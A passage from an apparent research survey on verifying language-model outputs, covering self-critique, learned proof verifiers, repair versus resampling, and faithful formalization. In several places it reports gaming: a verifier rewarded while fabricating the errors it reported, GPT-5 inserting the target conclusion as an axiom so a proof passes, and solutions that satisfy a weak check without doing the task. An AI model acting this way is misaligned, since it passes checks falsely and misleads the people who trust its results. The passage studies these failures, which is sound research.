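That step fails when a rule determines what is true. A model that has never seen the statement "572 < 120523" can still work out that it is correct. Kalai and Vempala exclude such *systematic* facts and see no statistical reason for models to get them wrong. The anonymous reviewer of Gasparro and Ciancarini's paper objected that mazes and job schedules belong to this excluded class, since a maze's layout determines whether a path goes through a locked door.

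The theorem therefore has little bearing on symbolic verifiers. A Python interpreter can't determine what someone had for lunch without a record of it, and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors on questions the interpreter can answer by computation.

The reviewer also objected that a theorem about the distribution of a model's outputs doesn't imply an architectural inability. Kalai and Vempala's bound holds for any learning algorithm, so it doesn't identify a defect specific to today's networks. It also doesn't rule out a model that recognizes its own hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal state or its answers to follow-up questions, and they consider this consistent with their theorem. A model trained to predict text would write plausible guesses even if it could tell they were guesses. In Gasparro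 and Ciancarini's own maze study, one of the two reasoning models solved every maze without running any code.

Their remaining support comes from experiments that showed how badly particular models checked their own work at the time. Such experiments can't prove that self-checking is impossible.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains: graph coloring, Blocks World, the renamed version of Blocks World, and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.

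In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged whether it was correct in response to a separate prompt. If it approved the answer, the loop ended. Otherwise, the next prompt included its critique and all earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In three other conditions, a sound program checked the answers instead. When an answer was wrong, the program reported only that it was wrong in one condition, the first error in another, and every error in the third. In the resampling conditions, GPT-4 received the original prompt repeatedly until the sound program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

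| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocks World | Renamed Blocks World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier, "wrong" only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound verifier, all errors | not run | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Resampling, up to 15 attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
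| Resampling, up to 25 attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

Self-critique lowered the score in three of the four domains, while a sound verifier raised it in all four. Extra attempts alone didn't help. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers without a verifier, the scores were 6, 14, 42 and 4 percent, about the same as for a single attempt.

They also tested GPT-4 separately as a verifier:

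| Domain | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph coloring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocks World | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Renamed Blocks World | 0.5% | 97.1% |

When GPT-4 checked graph colorings, it rejected 113 of 118 correct ones. A loop with such a verifier would discard correct colorings and request new ones until the rounds ran out. GPT-4's approval wasn't evidence that a coloring was correct either, because it accepted 4.2 percent of correct colorings and 6.5 percent of wrong ones. If 16 percent of proposals are correct, as in GPT-4's single attempts, these rates imply that only 11 percent of the approved ones are. Its verdicts were 72 percent accurate overall, but rejecting every coloring would have been 76 percent accurate, because 76 percent of the colorings in the test were wrong.

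The Game of 24 result is harder to explain, because GPT-4 judged those answers fairly well and self-critique still didn't help. One possible reason is that the verification test drew on 1,000 puzzles of all difficulties, while the self-critique loop ran on the hardest 100. The critiques were also poor. GPT-4 sometimes calculated that an expression equals 24 but then marked it wrong, and on graph coloring its critiques cited edges that didn't exist.

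### Resampling and unequal difficulty

The resampling scores test the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, which assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In the Game of 24, *p* = 0.05 predicts 54 percent success within 15 attempts and 72 percent within 25, but the actual scores were 28 and 42 percent.

Differences in difficulty between puzzles would produce this shortfall. If GPT-4 always solved three of the 100 puzzles and had a 2 percent chance per attempt on each of the others, it would solve 5 percent in one attempt, 28 percent within 15 and 41 percent within 25. But the Game of 24 results alone can't confirm this explanation, because the 5 percent figure rests on only five solved puzzles, and a constant 2.2 percent chance on every puzzle would also give 28 percent within 15 attempts and 43 percent within 25.

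Graph coloring provides stronger evidence. If GPT-4 had a constant 16 percent chance of success on each attempt, it would color 93 percent of the graphs within 15 attempts, but it colored only 40 percent. Ten more attempts added only four percentage points, so most of the remaining graphs must have been much harder for it than the ones it had already colored. In Blocks World, it also improved little, from 68 percent after 15 attempts to 72 percent after 25, when a constant chance of success would have given nearly 100 percent at both points.

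### Reasoning models from 2024 on

OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, were far better than GPT-4 at producing correct answers on their own. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports that the smaller o1-mini solved 96 percent of a set of coloring problems from the GPT-4 research. On harder problems, an external verifier still made a large difference. The larger model, o1-preview, colored 64 percent of a set of 20-vertex graphs in one attempt and 94 percent in a loop with a sound verifier. Its score rose from 13 to 44 percent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from 10 to 65 percent on travel planning. Some of the gain came from allowing up to ten attempts, but without a verifier the system would have had no way to choose among them.

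A cheap model with a verifier could also beat a better model without one. On a calendar-scheduling test, o1-mini scored 94 percent for $2.70. GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't do extended reasoning, scored 97 percent for $2.48 with up to 50 attempts and a sound verifier.

The o1 models were poor at recognizing that a problem had no solution. Given 100 Blocks World problems with impossible goals, o1-preview identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. For the remaining 19, it returned an empty plan without explanation. A plan validator would have rejected all those false plans, but establishing that no plan exists takes a planner that can search all the possibilities.

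A model's criticism can be useful even when the model doesn't decide what passes. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained small models to suppress their recall of 20 well-known algorithms, then gave them programming problems that called for those algorithms. Python tests decided whether a submission passed, and after each failure the same model diagnosed what had gone wrong. Without the diagnosis, the models wrote less after each failure and soon gave up. The diagnosis kept them working and helped them succeed more often, but it didn't help them recover any additional algorithms.

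### Learned verifiers for mathematical proofs

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, and Lean can't check a proof until someone formalizes it. Several research groups have therefore trained language models to check ordinary-language proofs directly.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their proof-writing model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws in them. They had trained that verifier to match the scores of human experts, who gave 1 to a rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors and 0 to a seriously flawed one. But the verifier could get full reward for predicting the right score even if it made up the errors it reported. So they trained a second model, a *meta-verifier*, to check whether those errors were real.

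They then trained the proof writer to assess its own work as strictly as the verifier did. The final model wrote and checked proofs, revising them until one passed 64 separate checks, for at most 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Human experts judged that it also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. A model can therefore learn to check its own work well enough to improve it a great deal.

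*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that NVIDIA entered in the 2026 IMO, with no formal prover or other tools. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Two versions of the model each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. It accepted proofs for four problems, and the official graders gave all four full marks.

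In a later audit of 300 proofs from a different set of problems, this panel accepted 1.1 percent of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3 percent of the correct ones. Moshkov and colleagues chose this balance because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while rejecting a correct one usually only delays it. When they required 14 full-mark judgments instead of 16, the panel accepted 17 percent of the wrong proofs.

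In another large test, *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to judge 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level that human experts had labeled. They had picked proofs on which a weaker verifier gave inconsistent verdicts, so the errors were unusually hard to spot. They also trained their own verifier, which accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all approve it, and tested it on 94 of the proofs held out from its training. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula to show what share of accepted proofs would be correct if half of all submitted proofs were.

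| Verifier | Test | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Correct share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 888 proofs | 62.1% | 3.6% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 888 proofs | 51.0% | 6.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 888 proofs | 29.4% | 21.9% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning | 888 proofs | 26.7% | 21.1% | 75% |
| Kong and colleagues' verifier, 8 of 8 | 94 proofs | 15.0% | 20.6% | 84% |
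| NVIDIA panel, 14 of 16 | 300 proofs | 17.0% | 59.4% | 70% |
| NVIDIA panel, 16 of 16 | 300 proofs | 1.1% | 81.3% | 94% |

The three tests used different proofs, so rates from different tests aren't directly comparable. On the same 94 proofs used to test the trained verifier, GPT-5.5 accepted 20 percent of the wrong ones and rejected 37 percent of the correct ones.

Skill at writing proofs didn't reliably come with skill at checking them. On a matched set of doctoral-level problems, the rank correlation between the two across 11 models was only 0.21. Better proof writers were better at catching wrong proofs, but some of them also rejected many correct ones. GPT-5.5 wrote the best proofs, and when it rejected a correct proof, it was nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a real error. It rejected 73 percent of the wrong proofs, but that figure drops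 to 55 percent if its explanation must also agree with the experts' analysis.

A single accuracy figure hides these differences. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that its largest trained model averaged 82.4 percent accuracy on proofs labeled by people. The reliability of accepted proofs also depends on how many of the submitted proofs are correct. If only one in 20 were correct, just 47 percent of the proofs accepted by even the unanimous NVIDIA panel would be correct, based on the rates measured in its audit. That figure is probably too low, because the audit contained an unusually large share of wrong proofs that looked good.

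The audited rates may be too optimistic in another respect. The audit counted a proof as correct if a jury of three other language models gave it full marks, but different models can miss the same errors. When Moshkov and colleagues had this jury grade the proofs from the IMO run, the jury and their own verifiers both gave a total of about 32 points, while the official score was 30. Both sets of models gave too much credit on the same two problems.

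### Good on average or guaranteed

A sound verifier's guarantee holds no matter who wrote the artifact or how many attempts it took. But a learned verifier's false acceptance rate is an average over some collection of proofs, and it can change when the proofs change. A closed loop changes the proofs because it keeps revising until something passes, and an error the verifier can't detect passes as easily as a correct step. Shao and colleagues encountered a form of this problem as their proof writer improved. It produced errors that the verifier could miss in a single check, so they kept retraining the verifier on the new proofs.

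*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states that a learned checker's acceptance can count as a guarantee only if the checker's chance of passing a false claim has an upper limit that holds for every strategy the claim's author might use. Good average performance doesn't provide such a limit, because a checker can do well on average and still miss certain errors every time.

Whether a checker misses errors at random or always misses the same ones matters most when a system repeats its checks. Suppose two checkers each miss half of all errors on a single check. The first has an independent 50 percent chance of missing each error on each check, so an error has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of surviving 64 checks. The second always misses the same half, so 64 checks catch no more errors than one.

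Real learned verifiers make at least some errors of the second kind. In the NVIDIA audit, the panel accepted a proof that the jury scored at zero because one step was invalid and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. All three versions of the model, including one that wasn't on the panel, had given it full marks eight times out of eight. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found similar behavior in a test of 21 proofs. Ordinary model-based checkers repeatedly approved the same invalid proofs over three trials, so random variation can't explain the failures.

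A stricter system in that test, which checked each step separately, caught all ten invalid proofs and passed eight of the eleven valid ones. But with only ten invalid proofs in the sample, the rate at which it accepts invalid proofs could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Nobody has to estimate this rate from a sample for the graph coloring verifier, because a short proof about its code can show that it examines every edge.

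## Does the model need to be told what went wrong?

A sound verifier only has to return pass or fail to keep wrong artifacts out. Most closed loops also show the model its failed artifact and an error message, and Gasparro and Ciancarini include both in operability, as semantic persistence and interpretable feedback. Resampling without either offers the same guarantee, so they are worth including only if they produce more successes than an equal number of fresh attempts.

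Olausson and colleagues made this comparison for computer programs in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2024). Once they accounted for the extra computation that repair requires, its gains were often modest and sometimes absent. They suspected that the models were bad at explaining their own errors. Explanations from a stronger model produced much larger gains, and explanations from people improved even GPT-4's repairs.

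Verma (2026) shows in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* that the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model attempted 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure.

| What a retry receives | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Original prompt only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
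| Failed program, marked as wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and failing test | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The content of the test results made no measurable difference at any model size. For the smallest model, feedback seems to add 12 points over no retries, but resampling added 18 points and used half as many output tokens.

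### Separating the failed proof from the error message

A repair prompt usually combines a failed attempt, an error message and an instruction to try again. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) separates these parts for Lean proofs. Li and Li tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, with extended reasoning switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialized in Lean. They used difficult problems from MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics stated in formal language.

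For each problem, Li and Li chose one failed proof by the model under test and kept it constant across the comparison. They sampled four new proofs from each version of the prompt and counted the problem as solved if Lean accepted at least one. The prompts in every row below the second include the retry instruction and a notice that an earlier attempt had failed.

| Prompt | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
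|---|---|---|
| Theorem only | 15 | 29 |
| Retry instruction | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| With the error message | 41 | 30 |
| With a random wrong message | 39 | 32 |
| With a similar wrong message | 47 | 32 |
| With the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| With the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| With the failed proof and a random wrong message | 26 | 16 |
| With the failed proof and a similar wrong message | 27 | 12 |
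| With another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Showing Qwen its failed proof cut the number of solved problems from 33 to 18. Adding the error message raised it to 40, a gain of 13.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 7.2 to 19.2). But Qwen solved 45 with the retry instruction alone. The difference between 40 and 45 could easily be chance, and the success rates per attempt were nearly equal, at 106 and 110 of 668. DeepSeek-Prover solved 34 problems with the instruction alone and 12 with the proof and message, a gap of 16.1 points (10.2 to 22.6).

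The wrong messages came from other problems, some chosen at random and others matched to the correct message in length and general type of error. Comparing them with correct messages shows whether a model uses a message's content or merely reacts to seeing a message. When Qwen could see its failed proof, it solved 40 problems with the correct message and 26 or 27 with the wrong ones, so the content mattered. Without the proof, correct messages did no better than wrong ones. Li and Li repeated the comparison between correct and random messages with 16 more samples per problem, and the correct ones did better by only 1.7 points (−2.1 to 5.6).

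The retry instruction is a single sentence asking for a correct and complete proof. Adding it to the theorem tripled the number of problems Qwen solved, from 15 to 45, and made the typical response almost four times as long. A loop that added such a sentence only when it returned feedback could make the feedback look far more useful than it was. The error message also helped less without the instruction. Qwen then solved 46 problems with the failure notice alone, 23 with the failed proof added, and 28 with the error message added as well. The message therefore gained 5 problems without the instruction, compared with 22 with it.

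Small differences in the table mean little, because irrelevant wording can produce them too. When Li and Li put a sentence of random words before the retry instruction, Qwen solved between 42 and 49 problems, depending on the words.

Error messages helped Qwen mostly on the 50 problems where its failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version of the language that Lean 4 rejects. Qwen solved 8 of these with the failed proof, 25 with the message added and 31 with the instruction alone. On the other 117 problems, it solved 10, 15 and 14.

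The error messages for DeepSeek-Prover were often less useful. In 18 cases, the message named an identifier that Lean didn't recognize. All 18 identifiers were valid in the 2024 version of Mathlib, but the library had since changed them. The messages located the fault but didn't give the new name, which the model may never have seen.

### Copying a failed attempt

When shown its failed proof, Qwen reproduced it exactly in 16.6 percent of new attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8 percent. Each copy wasted an attempt, because the verifier will reject the same proof again. When Li and Li instead showed the models a failed proof of another theorem, they reproduced their own failed proofs in only 0.6 and 1.6 percent of attempts, and the number of solved problems recovered. The harm therefore came from seeing their own failed proofs, not from a longer prompt or from Lean code in general.

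A rough calculation suggests that wasted attempts could explain most of the harm. With only the instruction and failure notice, 92 of DeepSeek-Prover's 548 attempts passed. If 60.8 percent of attempts were wasted on copies and the rest passed at that same rate, 36 would pass. The actual number was 25, so copying could account for 56 of the 67 lost successes.

For Qwen, the same calculation accounts for only 13 of 45, so imitation was probably more important than exact copying. On the problems with a Lean 3 proof, showing that proof raised the share of new attempts containing the obsolete keyword from 32.5 to 73.5 percent. Both calculations assume that copies were spread evenly over easy and hard problems, and Li and Li caution that their experiment doesn't prove that copying caused the losses.

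Verma found similar behavior in small code models. When the model could see its failed program, between 33 and 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to it, against 2 to 14 percent with resampling. Seeing the failed program hurt the weakest model most. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which solved 20 percent of tasks at the first attempt, scored 14 points lower than with resampling, while Qwen 7B, which solved 71 percent, scored 2 points lower. Verma's explanation is that models of all sizes stick to their first attempt, but a better model's failed attempt is a better place to start. If the trend continues, the loss may disappear in the strongest models, but the evidence comes from six small-model configurations.

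### Up to 64 attempts

In a real loop, the record of failures grows with every round. Li and Li tested such a loop on 11 problems per model, with ten runs per problem and up to 64 attempts per run. Long histories had to drop their oldest entries, so later prompts with proofs and messages typically contained the last 7 failures for Qwen and the last 18 for DeepSeek-Prover. The resampling figures come from 640 independent attempts per problem.

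| Record kept in the prompt | Qwen | DeepSeek-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| None (resampling) | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Error messages | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Similar wrong messages | 57.3% | 81.8% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and their error messages | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and similar wrong messages | 20.9% | 22.7% |

With failed proofs in the prompt, Qwen scored 23.6 points higher with correct messages than with wrong ones (interval 12.7 to 35.5). It still scored 18.3 points lower than with resampling. The experiment used so few problems that the interval for that difference runs from 41.8 points lower to 5.3 higher, so it doesn't establish that repair was worse. DeepSeek-Prover scored 50.7 points lower with repair than with resampling (interval 34.5 to 66.4), a difference well beyond chance.

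After four attempts, Qwen's repair runs had succeeded 25 percent of the time, against 24 percent for resampling. After 16 attempts, repair had succeeded 36 percent of the time and resampling 46 percent. About two thirds of the repair attempts exactly repeated an earlier proof. When the prompt contained only error messages, the exact repeats disappeared, but the success rate was no higher than with resampling.

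Comparing equal numbers of attempts also favors repair, because a repair prompt includes earlier failures and so uses more tokens. Qwen's repair attempts averaged 9,144 input tokens and 1,640 output tokens, while a fresh attempt used 115 input tokens and 2,696 output tokens. A budget of 200,000 tokens therefore allows about 71 fresh attempts, or about 19 repairs at the average length. At that budget, repair trailed resampling by 25.9 points for Qwen (2.4 to 50.4) and 73.5 for DeepSeek-Prover (53.5 to 89.8). The Qwen result is borderline, because a stricter test suited to so few problems gives *p* = 0.066.

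The comparison most favorable to repair counts only output tokens. By this measure, the two methods were level for Qwen at 20,000 tokens, with an uncertainty of almost 20 points either way. For DeepSeek-Prover, repair was still 28 points behind at 5,000 tokens.

### Studies in which feedback helped

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) reports large gains from feedback. Five recent models had to prove that the two programs in a pair always behave alike, for 100 pairs in each of two small languages. A checker tested how the steps of each proof fitted together, and the solver cvc5 tested the claims the model had left as assumptions. Feedback raised the share of proofs that passed from 56.4 percent to 79.7 percent.

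The unaided model wrote one proof, while the assisted model could write three complete proofs, correct its formatting and add smaller proofs for its assumptions. Wang and colleagues scored the best result. If every task had the model's average chance of success, three independent attempts without feedback would have raised Claude Opus 5.5 from 54.5 to 91 percent, GLM-5.3 from 53 to 90, and GPT-6 Luna from 40.5 to 79. With feedback, the three models scored 97.5, 79.5 and 73.5 percent, respectively.

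Those predictions are probably too high, because tasks differ in difficulty. Feedback may therefore have helped all three models, but testing this would require a comparison with three fresh proofs.

Judging by the published counts, the workflow also seems to have discarded some accepted proofs. Of the 436 tasks on which the first proof failed, 303 ended with an accepted one. Together with the 564 that passed at once, that makes 867, but only 797 tasks had an accepted proof at the end, so the other 70 must have had one and lost it. The workflow requires proofs of assumptions even after the solver has validated them, and Wang and colleagues note that this step can introduce errors. A controller that kept the first accepted proof would have scored 86.7 percent.

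*SpecLoop* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the value of a diagnosis. Each model described a digital circuit in words, then rebuilt the circuit from that description alone. An equivalence checker compared the result with the original. One version of the loop returned only pass or fail, and the other also returned compiler errors and counterexamples. Both allowed up to three descriptions. The final score was the share of descriptions from which another model, GPT-5 Codex, could build a circuit that passed its tests.

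Averaged over six models and two benchmarks, the score was 78.5 percent with one description, 80.6 percent with pass or fail and 81.9 percent with the full diagnosis. Pass or fail alone produced more than half of the gain. The full diagnosis did better than pass or fail in eight of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, worse in three and equally well in one. If the diagnosis made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23 percent of the time. Chang and colleagues gave both versions the same number of attempts but didn't equalize tokens.

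A robotics experiment compared feedback with resampling at equal numbers of attempts and at equal numbers of tokens. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm. After a failure, the model received short instructions chosen for that type of failure, such as to grasp an object before lifting it, and wrote a new program without seeing the old one. It recovered from 85.3 percent of 252 failures within five retries, compared with 68.3 percent for resampling. The advantage was still 15 points when both methods had 5,000 tokens.

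But the advice didn't have to match the failure. Instructions chosen for a different type of failure led to 86.1 percent recovery, and so did one fixed set of instructions per task. The advice helped by giving general information about the task, which the model could have had from the start. In a separate test, including the fixed instructions in the first prompt raised first-attempt success from 19.3 to 36.9 percent, although that prompt also worded the request differently. Asking the model to edit its failed program, with the matching advice, led to only 21.4 percent recovery.

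Advice can also be harmful. One task required the robot to grasp a nut by its rim, but the standard advice was to grasp objects at the center. Recovery was 82.5 percent with the advice and 97.5 percent with resampling.

A model can thus do better with feedback than with only its failed attempt, yet no better than if it started over. Li and Li report the same pattern in Iscan's *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026). Small code models repaired programs better with real test results than with generic facts in the same format, but repair and resampling solved the same number of tasks overall.

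### When a diagnosis should help

Diagnoses should be most useful for long artifacts with local faults. Suppose an artifact has 50 parts and the model gets each one right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A fresh attempt is entirely correct with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7 percent, so resampling takes 13 attempts on average. Now suppose the verifier identifies one faulty part per round and the model rewrites only that part. Each part fails 0.05/0.95 times on average before it comes out right, and each failure costs one round. Repair then takes

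1 + 50 × 0.05/0.95 = 3.6 attempts.

With 100 parts, the averages are 169 attempts for resampling and 6.3 for repair. With five parts, both are about 1.3.

Repair has no such advantage when the whole approach is wrong. Suppose 30 percent of first attempts use an approach that can work, and the model never changes its approach during repair. Repair then succeeds at most 30 percent of the time, whereas each fresh attempt has a new chance to pick a workable approach. The table continues the example with 50 parts and adds a loop that starts over after every eight attempts.

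| Attempts allowed | Resampling | Repair | Repair with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 9% | 22% | 22% |
| 8 | 17% | 30% | 30% |
| 16 | 31% | 30% | 51% |
| 64 | 78% | 30% | 94% |

In Qwen's runs on Lean proofs, repair also kept up early and fell behind later, though it never had a clear lead. Unlike the model in this example, real models may break a correct part while fixing a faulty one. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites earlier work that describes the choice between repair and resampling as one between exploiting the current program and exploring new ones. It also cites evidence that repair can do worse than resampling in competitive programming, where the hard part is understanding the problem.

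The successful repairs mostly fit this pattern. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a model described a counter correctly except that it said the reset took effect immediately instead of at the next clock tick. The counterexample showed the rebuilt counter at 0 when the original was at 10, and the model corrected the reset. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar repair to a formal planning problem. A planner's diagnosis pointed to a missing condition, and one small edit made the problem solvable.

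In the equivalence proofs, which can run to dozens of steps, models recovered from 79 percent of failures caused by a faulty step, but from only 37 percent of those in which the proof was aimed at the wrong conclusion. Plans also have many steps, and in experiments by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 did better with a verifier's critiques than with an equal number of fresh attempts in Blocks World, but not in graph coloring.

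### Interpretable feedback and semantic persistence

A loop can succeed without interpretable feedback. In most of the matched comparisons, resampling with only a pass/fail verdict did at least as well as repair. Correct error messages helped Qwen, but mainly by offsetting the harm of having its failed proof in the prompt. In the runs of up to 64 attempts, the success rate was 58 percent when the history only marked earlier attempts as failed and 64 percent with error messages. With 11 problems, that difference is too small to establish. Interpretable feedback is better understood as a way to speed up repair on suitable tasks than as a condition for grounding.

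Semantic persistence is harder to defend if it means that each attempt must build on the last. Resampling violates that requirement, and for both models in Li and Li's study, keeping failed proofs in the prompt was the most damaging choice. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a model needs the artifact, with its meaning unchanged, to use an error message about it. Gasparro and Ciancarini list the two conditions separately, but the Qwen results suggest that each helps only when the other is met, because the message had no detectable value without the proof, and including the proof alone was harmful.

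These results may not carry over to leading models with better-organized memories. Li and Li point to a theorem-proving agent by Requena and colleagues (2026) that combines such models with library search and a managed record of earlier work. The agent solved problems with fewer samples and at lower cost when it refined its work iteratively than when it made repeated single attempts.

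## Does a passed check establish what the user asked?

A passed check establishes that an artifact meets a specification. But users usually ask questions and read answers in ordinary language, so a language model may have to translate before and after the check. A mistake in either translation can give the user a wrong answer even if the verifier worked correctly.

### Formalization, decision and narration

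In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) divide the process into three steps. In *formalization*, a language model turns the question into a logical formula φ. In *decision*, a solver *D* determines whether any assignment of values makes φ true. The solver returns a verdict *v*, either "sat" (satisfiable) or "unsat", along with a certificate. In *narration*, a model turns the verdict into the answer *a* that the user reads.

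They consider yes-or-no questions and define faithfulness separately for each step. Let φ\* be the formula the user intended, ρ the rule that converts a verdict into a yes or no, and *ê*(*a*) the conclusion stated in the answer.

- Formalization is faithful when *D*(φ) = *D*(φ\*), so that the written formula and the intended one get the same verdict.
- The verdict is faithful when *v* = *D*(φ).
- Narration is faithful when *ê*(*a*) = ρ(*v*).

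The solver's certificate supports only the second equation. For "sat", the certificate is an assignment that a program can check by substituting it into φ. For "unsat", it is a proof that no assignment satisfies φ. Both certificates are about φ as written, not the user's request or the wording of the answer.

If the formalization, solving and narration are all faithful, the answer is correct. But a correct answer doesn't establish that all three were faithful, because when only two answers are possible, a wrong formalization followed by a wrong narration can produce the right one by accident. If formalization is faithful 90 percent of the time and narration 99 percent, independently, then even with a perfect solver all three steps are faithful only about 89 percent of the time.

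### A schedule that passes with two jobs on one machine

A workshop has three jobs. Job A takes three hours and job B takes two, both on machine 1. Job C takes one hour on machine 2 and can't start until A has finished. The user asks whether all three can finish within four hours. With *a*, *b* and *c* as the starting times, a model writes these constraints:

*a*, *b*, *c* ≥ 0; *a* + 3 ≤ 4; *b* + 2 ≤ 4; *c* + 1 ≤ 4; *c* ≥ *a* + 3.

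The solver returns "sat" with *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and *c* = 3, and a checker confirms that these values meet every constraint. But the schedule has machine 1 running A and B at the same time for the first two hours. The encoding omits the rule that one machine can't run two jobs at once, which is the kind of omission that caused trouble in the Clingo trials. For machine 1, the rule is

*a* + 3 ≤ *b* or *b* + 2 ≤ *a*.

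With this rule, the verdict is "unsat", because machine 1 has five hours of work. The correct answer is no.

Now suppose the deadline is five hours. Both versions of the formula are satisfiable, so the incomplete one counts as faithful under Huang and Deng's definition, and the answer "yes" is correct. But the solver can return the impossible schedule with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0. A user who wants a schedule needs a formula with the same solutions as the intended one, not just the same verdict.

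An omitted rule does more damage when the user asks for the shortest schedule. Without the rule, the minimum is four hours, and in every four-hour schedule A runs from hour 0 to hour 3 while B starts no later than hour 2. The jobs always overlap, so an optimizing solver will always return an impossible schedule. *OptArgus* (2026) describes the same effect in inventory planning. If the code leaves out the equation that links each period's stock to the previous one, the plan can include stock that has no source, which makes it look cheaper than it could really be. In general, optimizing against a weak specification can produce outputs that pass the check without doing the task.

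An omitted rule can only add solutions, so "unsat" remains trustworthy. If no schedule meets the shorter list of constraints, none meets the full list. A needless extra rule can only remove solutions, so "sat" remains trustworthy but "unsat" becomes doubtful. A user who knew that omission was the only likely fault could therefore rely on "unsat" but not on "sat".

### How often formalization goes wrong

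In an early measurement, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) rated 38 of 150 randomly chosen machine translations of mathematical statements (25.3 percent) as perfect. *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) repeats this result as the success rate of OpenAI's Codex on high-school-level problems. Codex is now several generations old.

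Later studies often report how many translations compile, but compiling is a much weaker test. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate the premises into Lean axioms, translate the conclusion into a theorem, and prove or refute it. When they did all this in one pass, 87 to 99 percent of the outputs compiled, depending on the model and the prompt. These rates show that the code obeyed Lean's rules, but they are no evidence that the axioms matched the English.

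Kim and colleagues looked for cases where a wrong translation had made a proof possible, and found no systematic pattern in the one-pass condition. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof. The results were worse when a first stage fixed the translation and a second stage had to prove the theorem. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analyzed, the new axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. A program can catch added axioms by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to detect, because it made them in the first stage and then reasoned consistently from them. In a one-pass example, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the language model that served as judge didn't flag the error.

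*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between compiling and being faithful on 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a separate random sample, this test agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newest systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

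| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Rejections that were translation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

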